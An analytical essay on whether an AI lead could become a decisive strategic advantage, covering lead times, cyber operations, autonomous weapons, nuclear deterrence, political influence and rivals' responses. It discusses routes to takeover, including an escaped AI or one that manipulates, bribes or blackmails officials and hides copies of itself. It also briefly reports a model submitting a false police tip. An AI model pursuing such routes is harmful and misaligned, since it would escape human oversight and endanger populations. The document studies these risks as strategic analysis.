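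The world's productive capital is worth about $400 trillion, far more than any company could buy, so a company with a monopoly on AI would have to grow its own. Suppose it acquires $1 trillion of robots and factories and keeps its monopoly for nine more months. If this capital copies itself once a month, it doubles nine times and reaches $512 trillion. If it doubles once a year, roughly the rate Davidson expected shortly after human-level AI arrives, it reaches only $1.7 trillion.

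Davidson later decided that this calculation started too early. He thought it should estimate how fast machines could multiply after a software explosion, when the company's AI might be far beyond human level and better at designing them. This made the scenario more plausible to him, though he still thought it probably wouldn't happen. A company is easier to coordinate than a country, so it would have less trouble keeping its technology from spreading. But its government would have to let a private firm accumulate more industry than the rest of the world combined.

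### One project against everyone else

In a 2019 essay for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo replied to the objection that a winning project would have to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined, which sounds absurd for a company. He accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's expectation that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He had already argued that a 30-year lead could be decisive, and at that speed the equivalent lead would be only 0.3 to 3 years. He put the chance that some project or AI could gain a decisive advantage in such a world at 30 percent or more.

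He argued mainly that a leader can use everyone else's ideas while withholding its own. Suppose ten projects each discover ten ideas a month, and nine publish everything while one publishes nothing. After a year, the nine each have the same 1,080 ideas. The secretive project has those and another 120, although it produced only a tenth of the total.

Secrecy would have to last, and Kokotajlo thought it could. He argued that leaks and spying depend on people, who would not become 10 to 100 times better at them. Investors could cover a project's losses, as Google's parent company did for years with its AI laboratory DeepMind. Britain's laws had failed to keep its early industrial machinery in the country, but Kokotajlo thought a single project could keep secrets better than a whole economy. He imagined the leading AI companies becoming secretive and the lead narrowing to six months, which he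 said would still equal 15 to 150 years of Industrial Revolution progress. At the speed-ups he assumed, 10 to 100 times, six months would equal 5 to 50 years, so only the upper part of the range would reach the 30 years he considered enough.

Kokotajlo later found that he had made a more serious mistake by confusing a lead in ideas with a lead in time. In the example, each of the nine open projects gains 90 ideas a month, so the 120 secret ideas are worth 40 days. If all ten projects start working ten times faster, the same 120 ideas are worth four days. He compared the situation to two cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. If both accelerate under their own power, they stay three seconds apart while the distance between them grows. If a strong wind provides 90 percent of the push for both, the distance barely grows and the gap in seconds shrinks sharply. He still thought a decisive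 advantage was possible in a slow takeoff, but he now saw a strong automatic force against it whenever many projects contribute to progress.

The correction also applies to the conversion formula. With a future speed-up of 100, today's three-month lead becomes a 25-year technology lead only if the frontrunner speeds up through discoveries it keeps to itself. If the whole field speeds up through shared discoveries, the calendar lead shrinks in proportion to the speed-up and the technology lead stays about the same.

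Christiano objected, as he had in 2014, that hoarding an invention earns less than selling it, so a project that refuses to sell will fall behind in funding and computing power. This happens quickly when the economy is growing very fast, because even a rich investor who backs a secretive project this year will be poor in three years compared with those who sold. Kokotajlo answered that a government could tax the booming economy and spend the proceeds on a secret project. Christiano did not dispute that a major power might pull ahead and win a war, but he doubted that something much smaller could.

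Developers can also compromise between selling and hoarding by selling what their AI does without revealing how it works, which is how AI companies now earn their money. Anthropic described its redactions to METR's assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Kokotajlo was therefore roughly right that frontrunners would learn to keep their methods to themselves, though they didn't have to stop selling. Whether this secrecy has kept their rivals behind is an empirical question.

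### The gaps between developers in late 2026

A follower's lag is easiest to measure for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes each one's score on a common index and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On December 3, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It was 93 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had reached its score at the beginning of September. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

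Such figures depend on the date, since the gap grows by a day every day until the next release. Kimi had been only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. When they were released, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. These gaps have shown no clear trend since 2024. But if the frontrunners now progress twice as fast, the same number of days puts them twice as far ahead in technology.

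Other measurements give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models were four months behind on average in the first months of 2026. In October it estimated a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks in the summer, down from six to ten for earlier models. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on those whose questions are secret. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so public benchmarks probably understate the gap.

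The leading companies are even closer to each other. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that in October the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's best model 58 points and Kimi 55, and gave 53 each to another Anthropic model and to models from OpenAI and Google.

But these are the models that companies chose to release. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a frontrunner's best internal model is three months ahead of its public one, and an open-weight developer releases everything at once, an apparent gap of three months is really six. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the recent acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are counted. He also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who guesses that the companies run their own models with roughly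 10,000 times as much computing power as outsiders can use. The practical gap may therefore be several times the public one, but nobody outside the companies can measure it.

### Ideas leak, chips don't

How long a lead lasts depends on what it consists of. A lead in ideas can be harder to keep than a lead in data centres, because employees can take ideas with them when they leave. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is less than outsiders had typically estimated.

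If that is right, a lead consists largely of ideas, which helps followers because the computation needed to match an existing model falls quickly. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. An earlier, widely used estimate was a factor of three. At the new rates, a follower with a tenth of the frontrunner's computing power could match today's best model in seven to ten months, though the frontrunner would have advanced further by then.

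But some algorithmic ideas are worth more to laboratories with more chips, so a laboratory with few chips would get only part of their value by stealing them. Earlier research had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the main innovations on small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Much of the rest seems to come from innovations whose benefit grows with scale. The best example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives Gundlach and colleagues' estimates of its advantage over the design it replaced: about 6-fold in very small training runs, 28-fold in runs a hundred times larger, and, by extrapolation, 91-fold at the scale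 its inventors used when they introduced it in 2017.

Researchers also need computing power to find the ideas, because they have to try them out. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though the final training runs are modest in size. Computing power also limits what a party can do with a finished model. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July, because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Moonshot still planned to release the weights, which would let other organisations run the model on their own chips. A thief who stole a superintelligent model but had a tenth of the owner's chips could run only about a tenth as many copies.

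Ideas may become harder to steal once AI does most of the research. Kokotajlo expects fewer leaks, since hardly any humans would know the important secrets and a human spy can't join a team of AIs. But a single successful theft could do more damage than decades of ordinary leaks, because anyone who copied the AI's files would have the whole research staff.

Besides ideas and chips, user feedback and revenue can add to a lead. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training their models directly on feedback from users, which a developer that gives its model away may never see. Revenue pays for the next round of investment.

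A lead that rests only on ideas is therefore likely to be short. A lead in chips lasts longer, but ten times as many chips do not make progress ten times faster, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. The best way to gain a lasting lead is probably to use a brief lead in algorithms to acquire AI chips, as Davidson's imaginary company does when it buys most of the world's supply. This would require willing sellers and governments that allowed the sales.

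### When an explosion might come

A lead of a few months becomes dangerous only if research speeds up enormously, and forecasts of when that will happen differ by more than a decade. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had earlier thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November 2026, however, he wrote that he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

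Extrapolation gives even earlier dates. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's internal figures and found that its AI would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. METR observed no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, though Anthropic redacted some of the material, including METR's analysis of bottlenecks. A speed-up of 2 is also far short of one of 100. But the trend has surprised people before. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the question closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

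We can't infer from any of these dates who would be ahead, or by how much. Even if Patel is right about 2030, several companies could get there within weeks of each other, using largely the same methods. One company or country could still enter the explosion with most of the world's chips and a year's worth of secrets if Erdil is right about 2040. We also can't infer much from a date about how fast factories would grow. If AI research reached 100 times its normal pace in 2028 and factories grew no faster than they do now, a three-month lead would equal 25 years of normal progress in software but only three months of factory growth.

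## What stands between a technology lead and control

A frontrunner that was 25 years ahead in software but only three months ahead in factory output would have excellent weapon designs but very few weapons built from them. To control the world, it would have to deal with rivals that already have armies, satellites and nuclear missiles. People who expect AI to give someone a decisive strategic advantage have proposed several ways to do this, each with a weakness.

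### The same questions for every route

Pimpale suggests judging each route by a fixed list of questions. Slightly condensed, they ask what technology the route assumes, who could use it, what materials it needs, how long it takes and what others could do to stop it. Time matters because some people would control a superintelligence only briefly. A rogue employee might have it for a few hours and the leaders of a coup for a few days, while a government could have it for years. For four commonly discussed routes, the answers are roughly these:

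| Route | Technology | Who could use it | Materials | Time | Counters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | AI that finds and exploits unknown flaws (partly exists) | States, companies, an escaped AI | Computers and network access | Hours to weeks | Repairs, disconnected systems, backups |
| Mass-produced autonomous weapons | Drones and robots that fight without operators (partly exists) | States, perhaps very large companies | Factories, metals, batteries, chips | Months to years | Rival drones, jamming, attacks on factories |
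| Defeating nuclear forces | Near-perfect detection, sabotage or missile defence (doesn't exist) | A leading state, or an AI with a state's industry | Sensors worldwide, huge numbers of drones or interceptors | Years to build, under an hour to carry out | Submarines, mobile launchers, decoys, isolated command systems |
| Dominance without war | AI that does most work, or that outmanoeuvres human politicians | States, companies, an AI working through people | Much of the world's industry, or access to decision-makers | Years | Trade barriers, nationalisation, other AI suppliers |

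Pimpale also separates public capabilities from covert ones. A public capability, such as a nuclear arsenal, still works when everyone knows about it, so its owner can get results by threatening to use it. Rivals would neutralise a covert capability if they knew about it, so its owner can't make threats with it and has to use it to get results. Pimpale therefore expects covert capabilities to do more harm.

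Pimpale thinks the decisive technology would probably be one that people have already imagined. AI would reach the easier inventions first, and a party with a near-certain way to win would have little reason to wait for a better one while its rivals caught up. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, three decades before anyone built one. But Wells didn't know how the bombs would work, and a general who read the novel at the time would not have known how to prepare for them.

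### How far ahead is far enough?

Many advocates of an AI race want their country to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people in every area of thought. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether being first would be enough to overwhelm rivals. They number the levels of AI capability from 1 upwards. Advocates of racing seem to assume that a party whose AI reaches a certain level can defeat anyone even one level behind. If progress is continuous, there may be no such level. A party at level 30 might be able to overwhelm one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

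Even so, a lead of a few months could span 15 levels if AI advanced quickly enough. So the argument from continuity works well against people who expect a decisive advantage at a particular milestone, but much less well against people who expect an intelligence explosion.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that an intelligence explosion would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI. This is a good reason for a government not to race, but it doesn't make a decisive advantage less likely, since the AI itself might have one.

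Theft could also close the gap at any moment. AI companies are at about level 2 or 3 on a widely used five-level cybersecurity scale, and only level 5 would keep out a well-resourced state that made stealing a model a top priority.

### Cyber operations

Of the four routes, hacking needs the fewest materials and the least time, and AI has recently become much better at it. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a cyber range, a simulated network that an AI must break into and work through on its own. The range, called Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months building it and, unlike in its earlier ranges, did not plant a way in.

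OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the test network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute that runs the test had never seen in its ranges before. A model first completed one of the institute's easier ranges, a small and weakly defended network with a planted route, only in April.

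Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several conditions that favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking. Automated security controls were running, but no security team was monitoring the network or responding to attacks. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than intended. They had no passwords, but they started roughly where an intruder would be after gaining a foothold. The range was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users. However, the models had no internet access, and the institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models can probably do more than the range required.

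The test is strong evidence that AI can move through a well-protected network on its own from a foothold inside it. It doesn't show whether the models would stay hidden from alert defenders or do lasting damage. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, gives some reason to doubt that they would. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 100 percent of the time on simulated network attacks but only 52 percent of the time on evasion tasks, where it did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

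Disabling a state would be much harder than breaking into a company, even though attacks on 100,000 networks at $168 each would cost only about $17 million, less than a single fighter jet. The attacks would have to succeed almost simultaneously, since the first ones would alert everyone else, and some would have to reach systems that their owners keep disconnected from the internet. The damage would also have to last. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but the operators restored it within hours by working the switches by hand. In 2017, malware wiped out most of the computers of the shipping company Maersk, which rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in about ten days. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that few cyberattacks have had very large effects, even in wars involving states with leading cyber capabilities.

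Those attackers were human. A superintelligence could presumably attack far more systems at once and also interfere with repairs, but defenders would have AI too. Hacking mostly depends on secrecy, because a flaw is useless to an attacker once somebody has fixed it. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the developers of Linux, which runs much of the internet, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October. If it started in time, a rival whose AI was six months behind could find and fix many of the same flaws as the frontrunner.

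Defenders often start too late. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). He quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that all offensive problems are technical. A hospital defending itself, by contrast, has to test each update and keep its equipment running during installation. In the summer of 2026, when AI models from four companies reached real systems during security evaluations, most of them got in by basic means, such as exposed passwords.

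A frontrunner could probably use hacking to do great damage and to steal a great deal, including money and other people's AI models. It would be far less likely to succeed in keeping a large country disabled for months. Hacking looks more dangerous as the first step of another attack that might need only a few hours of confusion.

### Autonomous weapons and the importance of numbers

An attacker that wants to destroy shipyards or hold territory needs physical machines. Cheap drones that find their targets without an operator require no scientific breakthrough, so the main obstacle is making enough of them and getting them to where they would fight. An attacker with a million drones in Nevada would still have to move them across the Pacific to threaten Beijing.

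Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, cited by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, looked at earlier general-purpose technologies and thought it rather unlikely that AI advances would quickly bring military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having many of the most important weapons, such as drones. Since robotics has progressed comparatively slowly, AI might not speed up weapons manufacturing much, at least in the short term.

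A simple model from the First World War, by the British engineer Frederick Lanchester, shows how much numbers can matter. Let A and B be the sizes of two drone forces, and let a and b be the rates at which one drone on each side destroys enemy drones. If every drone can fire at every enemy drone, the first side loses bB drones per unit of time and the second loses aA. The quantity aA² − bB² then stays constant throughout the battle, so the first side wins if aA² is larger than bB² at the start. To beat 100,000 drones, a force of 10,000 needs drones that are more than 100 times as effective. If the drones fight one against one instead, they need to be only a little more than ten times as effective.

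Real battles are messier, but even a hundredfold advantage is conceivable. A drone that its opponents can't detect might destroy many of them before it is lost, and the Gulf War was about as one-sided. But a much smaller force needs a large advantage in quality to win, and that advantage shrinks if the other side also has decent AI. Ukraine built around two million drones in 2024 but could not drive out the Russian army, which also had drones.

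Aschenbrenner answers that AI would supply the numbers too. He imagines robot factories that build more robot factories, until the leader has millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. Whether this works depends on how fast the factories multiply. Suppose the frontrunner makes 100,000 drones a month and its rival steadily makes a million. If the frontrunner's output doubles every month, it will have built more drones in total than its rival by the end of the sixth month. If its output doubles every year, this will take more than five years, which would give the rival ample time to copy its methods and expand as well.

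The build-up would also be hard to hide. Satellites can detect new mines, power stations and factories, so other countries would know about a drone army large enough to conquer them long before it was ready. A small one might stay secret. Pimpale gives the example of an AI laboratory with a hidden swarm, which is valuable only as long as the state doesn't know about it. Such a swarm could threaten a few buildings in one capital, so it is more relevant to a coup than to world conquest, and the leaders of a successful coup would still have to deal with every other country.

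### How a second strike works

A country with excellent hackers and a vast drone army would still be vulnerable to nuclear weapons. Goldstein and Salib credit nuclear deterrence with preventing total war between the United States and the Soviet Union, since each side could expect to be destroyed in a second strike if it attacked. According to Pimpale, second-strike capability depends on three conditions: the victim's leaders must be able and willing to order retaliation, enough of their weapons must survive to carry it out, and the damage must matter to the attacker. An attacker would have to eliminate at least one of these conditions to dominate a nuclear power by force.

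States have put a lot of effort into protecting the first two. They keep missiles in hardened silos, on mobile trucks and on submarines that can hide in the deep ocean. Some missiles can also be launched before an attack arrives, since an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target. Britain has had at least one missile submarine on patrol at all times since 1969. Each carries a sealed letter in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. A decapitation strike, which kills a country's leaders, may therefore not prevent retaliation.

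Aschenbrenner nevertheless thinks superintelligence could probably eliminate a rival's nuclear deterrent. Better sensors might find even the quietest submarines and mobile launchers. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones might slip behind enemy lines and sabotage the weapons. Factories might turn out thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He also allows for entirely new inventions, such as a way to switch off all the nuclear weapons from a distance. He thinks a party with a lead of a couple of years could destroy a rival's military power without significant casualties of its own.

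The Modern War Institute's *An algorithmic loosening of the atomic screw* says it is "certainly possible" that superintelligence would produce a wonder weapon able to disable an enemy's command systems. But Aschenbrenner's examples differ greatly in how much industrial production they need. A frontrunner might develop a better way of analysing sensor data within weeks of an intelligence explosion. Covering the oceans with sensors or building thousands of interceptors per missile would take years of industrial growth, unless factories multiplied extremely fast.

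### A few surviving weapons are enough

Destroying 99 percent of a nuclear power's weapons could still end in catastrophe, because it could retaliate with the rest. Suppose a country has 300 nuclear missiles, and an attack has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, three missiles survive, and the chance that none survives is about 5 percent (0.99^300). If the attack has a 99.9 percent chance against each missile, the chance that none survives is 74 percent. To be 99 percent sure of destroying all 300, the attacker needs a success rate of about 99.997 percent against each missile.

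Missile defence could make up for some failures. Suppose three missiles survive, each carrying four warheads. A defence with a 90 percent chance of stopping each warhead has only a 28 percent chance of stopping all twelve. With three independent attempts at each warhead, each 90 percent likely to succeed, that chance rises to nearly 99 percent. This is why Aschenbrenner's thousands of interceptors matter. Mass production could threaten deterrence even if no single interceptor were very good.

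However, the attempts would not be independent. If one interceptor steers toward a decoy instead of a warhead, the next two may well do the same. Weapons also tend to survive in groups. An American missile submarine carries roughly 90 warheads, so an attacker that overlooked one submarine would face all 90.

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and if one of them wanted to rule the world by force, it might have to disarm the other eight. With a 95 percent chance of success against each, it would have a 66 percent chance of success against all eight. Some might surrender or take its side, but if it attacked them one at a time, the first attack would put the others on alert.

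In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, doubts that even an early superintelligence could disarm a rival before the rival noticed and intervened. States can keep their nuclear command systems physically separate from outside networks so that hackers can't disable them remotely. Tiny drones sent to block the launch mechanisms would be unlikely to reach every weapon. IAPS estimates that dozens of warheads might remain, and that the victim would probably fire them.

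The attacker would also have trouble estimating its chances of success. It could practise against copies of a rival's equipment but could never rehearse the whole attack on the rival's actual forces. Even a superintelligence that reasoned much better than any general couldn't work out how many launchers a rival had hidden if there were no evidence of them. The rival has an easier task, because it only needs to keep the attacker unsure and doesn't need to match its AI or win a battle. James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence is most plausible for cheap measures such as using decoys and moving launchers more often.

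The number of surviving weapons needed to deter an attack also depends on the attacker. In the early 1950s, the United States could have attacked the Soviet Union with much less fear of nuclear retaliation than later. According to Pimpale, President Eisenhower still recoiled from the expected death toll and said, "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." A dictator who cared little for the population might accept the loss of several cities to gain control of the world. An AI that had escaped human control might not value cities at all, in which case its enemies would have to threaten something it needed, such as data centres and power stations.

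A democratic government or a company with a lead of a few months in AI would almost certainly be unable to defeat a large nuclear power. The outcome would be much less certain if that lead had turned into years of automated industrial growth while the rival made no progress, because the rival would be defending itself with a few hundred old weapons against an enormous number of new machines.

### The danger of a partial ability

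AI could weaken second-strike capability long before anyone could eliminate it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that autonomous weapons could attack command centres and missiles very quickly, and that AI-based intelligence could make warheads and submarines easier to find. They add that militaries that rely on AI for decisions might have less time to think and to call the other side on a hotline. The paper also cites experiments in which language models showed worrying tendencies to escalate towards nuclear war, though it acknowledges that well-trained systems might decide more reliably than people.

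Some of these dangers can arise even if the ability isn't real. The RAND researchers Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn warned in 2018 that deterrence could suffer if a state merely appeared able to find its rival's weapons. The rival might then fear losing its arsenal, put its missiles on higher alert and treat an ambiguous radar signal as the start of an attack. A frontrunner partway to a decisive advantage could therefore end up in a nuclear war it hadn't planned and couldn't win.

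AI may also make more parties dangerous instead of making one party dominant. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, includes a debate about whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly give more parties destructive power. If AGI mainly spreads destructive power, more parties would have what Sotala calls a major strategic advantage, and it would be harder for any of them to dominate completely.

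### Dominance without war

A frontrunner could try to avoid a military contest. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) examines when an early lead in AGI would bring lasting economic dominance and when it would bring only temporary gains. The outcome depends on whether the advantage reinforces itself, as in Davidson's scenario of a country that outgrows all the others.

An economically dominant country could put pressure on others in many ways. If foreign hospitals, banks and factories ran on its AI, it could threaten to switch the service off. It could also buy influence, pay for other countries' defence or refuse to trade with governments that defied it. But economic superiority alone doesn't make other countries obey. South Korea's economy is more than fifty times the size of North Korea's, yet South Korea can't control the North's government. A poor country with nuclear weapons,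 its own food supply and a government willing to accept hardship can hold out for decades.

Using such pressure can also backfire. A country that switched off its AI services abroad would give every remaining customer a reason to find another supplier, and allies that felt threatened might move closer to its rivals. *Superpowers and AGI*, from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, looks at how the United States or China could lose as well as gain power and influence as AGI develops. A lead in AI could even weaken the leader at home, for instance if mass unemployment divided its people before the new wealth reached them.

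Military superiority would not remove these political difficulties. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* considers weapons that could disarm an enemy by cyberattack, locate its nuclear arsenal or outthink its commanders. Such weapons would give their owner a significant advantage, but several important constraints on turning military power into political results would remain, and some might get worse. Vietnam and Afghanistan show how far political results can fall short of military power.

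The last possibility is to win over the people who run other countries. An AI might persuade, bribe or blackmail officials, or become an adviser they no longer dared to ignore. If several governments took most of their advice from one company's AI, that company could influence all of them without force. This route needs hardly any materials, and it avoids the hardest problem in the military routes, which is that submarines and air gaps protect a country's weapons from an attacker. Those protections are useless if the leaders who control the weapons don't want to resist.

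Nuclear weapons can't save a state from political collapse. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads when it dissolved in 1991, and no foreign army had defeated it. But no outsider took control, and Russia kept the weapons and was soon pursuing its own policies again. To rule the world by influence, a party would have to capture the governments of all the major powers and then keep control of them through elections, purges and coups. It would also have to stay undetected for much of that time, while other people's AI systems might be looking for signs of manipulation. Governments could make this harder by using AI from several suppliers and comparing the advice. Nobody yet knows whether a superintelligence could be persuasive enough to succeed anyway.

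A frontrunner could combine several routes. It could use economic growth to pay for interceptors, hack an enemy's warning systems just before an attack, and have sympathetic officials delay the response. Each part could make up for weaknesses in another, so the combination might succeed where each route alone would fail. But a combined attack can't start until all of its parts are ready. If it needs thousands of interceptors or millions of drones, it has to wait for factories to build them, however quickly the AI finishes the plan.

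## Whether rivals could respond in time

Even a huge technology lead is decisive only if its holder can use it before others detect it, agree on a response and carry that response out. A frontrunner that has to wait for its factories gives others time to act.

### Two timelines

Suppose AI takes over most of the frontrunner's research. Rivals then need two months to notice, three to agree on a response and one to carry it out. Once the frontrunner has a superintelligence, it can attack by hacking and persuasion, which take two more months to prepare, or with new weapons, which take two years to build. These durations are all guesses, used for illustration.

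| End of month in which | Three-month takeoff | Three-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals notice | 2 | 2 |
| Rivals agree | 5 | 5 |
| Rivals complete their response | 6 | 6 |
| Superintelligence arrives | 3 | 36 |
| Attack by hacking and persuasion is ready | 5 | 38 |
| Attack with new weapons is ready | 27 | 60 |

In the three-month takeoff, the rivals respond in month 6, a month after the attack by hacking and persuasion and 21 months before the attack with new weapons. Even for stopping the new weapons, month 6 may be too late, because the frontrunner has by then had a superintelligence for three months. The superintelligence could have found the rivals' spies, repaired the flaws they meant to exploit and hidden copies of itself. To work, a response probably has to come by about month 3, which gives the rivals one month to act after they notice.

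In the three-year takeoff, the rivals could take three times as long over every step and still finish 18 months before the superintelligence arrived. But a slow takeoff is harder to recognise. If the first two years look like ordinary progress, and the rivals then need nine months to agree and three to act, they would finish only in month 36, just as the superintelligence arrives.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) conclude in *The Manhattan Trap* that a decisive military advantage would probably require an extremely rapid leap. If a lead grew slowly, the states falling behind would see that they were going to lose and would either intervene or keep up by adopting the same technology.

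### Noticing

Katzke and Futerman doubt that anyone could keep a superintelligence project secret. Outsiders can watch its electricity use, buildings, supply chains and researchers, and even the wartime Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. They wrote when such a project seemed to need the largest data centres, and they acknowledge that better algorithms could make it harder to spot. Kaplan's account of how little computation Anthropic's 2026 models took suggests this is already happening. A software explosion would also run on chips already installed, so satellite images would show the same building drawing about the same power before and during it.

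The first Soviet atomic test shows how much easier it is to detect an event than to predict it. American aircraft picked up radioactive dust within days of the test in August 1949, but American intelligence had thought the most likely date was mid-1953. An AI breakthrough would leave no comparable physical trace, so rivals may find it harder to detect.

Even developers can be slow to notice what their systems do. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A delay that long would take up most of a three-month takeoff. The tip was trivial and ended up marked as spam, so nobody had much reason to look for it. An intelligence service looking for a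 breakthrough would try harder, but it would have to break into a foreign developer's computers to find the kind of evidence that Anthropic had on its own.

METR's findings about Anthropic came out within weeks, but METR had the company's cooperation. A frontrunner that wanted to hide an intelligence explosion would not invite evaluators in.

A government may also know that a rival has a system without knowing what it can do. Rendall and colleagues point out that governments can count planes and missiles but can't easily count AI, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Even if a spy stole a complete set of test results, the government might still not know whether the model could find its own submarines.

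### Agreeing

Governments can decide quickly when the evidence is clear. On 14 October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy saw the pictures two days later, and a naval blockade began on the 24th, ten days after the photograph. Only one government had to act, and its ships were ready. But the missiles had started arriving about a month before the photograph.

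Several governments acting together take longer to respond. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China and asked its allies to do the same. Japan's rules took effect the following July and the Netherlands' in September, so three friendly countries needed eleven months to put a partial embargo in place. Rivals facing a frontrunner in AI would also have to convince themselves that the threat was real. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction unless they have concrete evidence.

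A state can save time by deciding in advance what it will do and preparing the means. This also makes it more likely to act on a false alarm.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the best-known plan for deciding in advance. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call the plan mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Each major power makes it known that it will sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI. This is meant to deter all of them from making such a bid, because each expects its own to fail.

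The sabotage can escalate. A state might begin by spying and then have insiders quietly spoil a training run. It could then launch cyberattacks on a data centre's power supply or cooling, and finally hit the building with missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend putting data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. On this view, states would threaten sabotage anyway, and the task is to make those threats less dangerous.

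MAIM requires states to detect dangerous projects in time, judge which ones warrant sabotage, and sabotage them successfully. A state that knows too little about rival projects may attack a harmless one or miss a dangerous one.

The line itself is also hard to draw. In nuclear deterrence, a state retaliates after an unmistakable event, an explosion, whereas AI research speeds up gradually. One possible threshold is fully automated research, but a company could say it had not reached that point because a few humans still approved experiments. Few governments would bomb a data centre because its owner was progressing twice as fast as before, but by the time it was progressing fifty times as fast, it might be too late to respond. A careful frontrunner could also advance in steps so small that no single one seemed to justify a war.

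Sabotage might do only limited damage to an AI project. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran soon replaced them. An AI company can keep copies of a model in many places, and its researchers would still remember their ideas if a data centre burned down. Losing half its chips would probably slow it by less than half. But if the frontrunner is only three months ahead, a three-month setback is enough to let the follower catch up. The follower may then become the next target.

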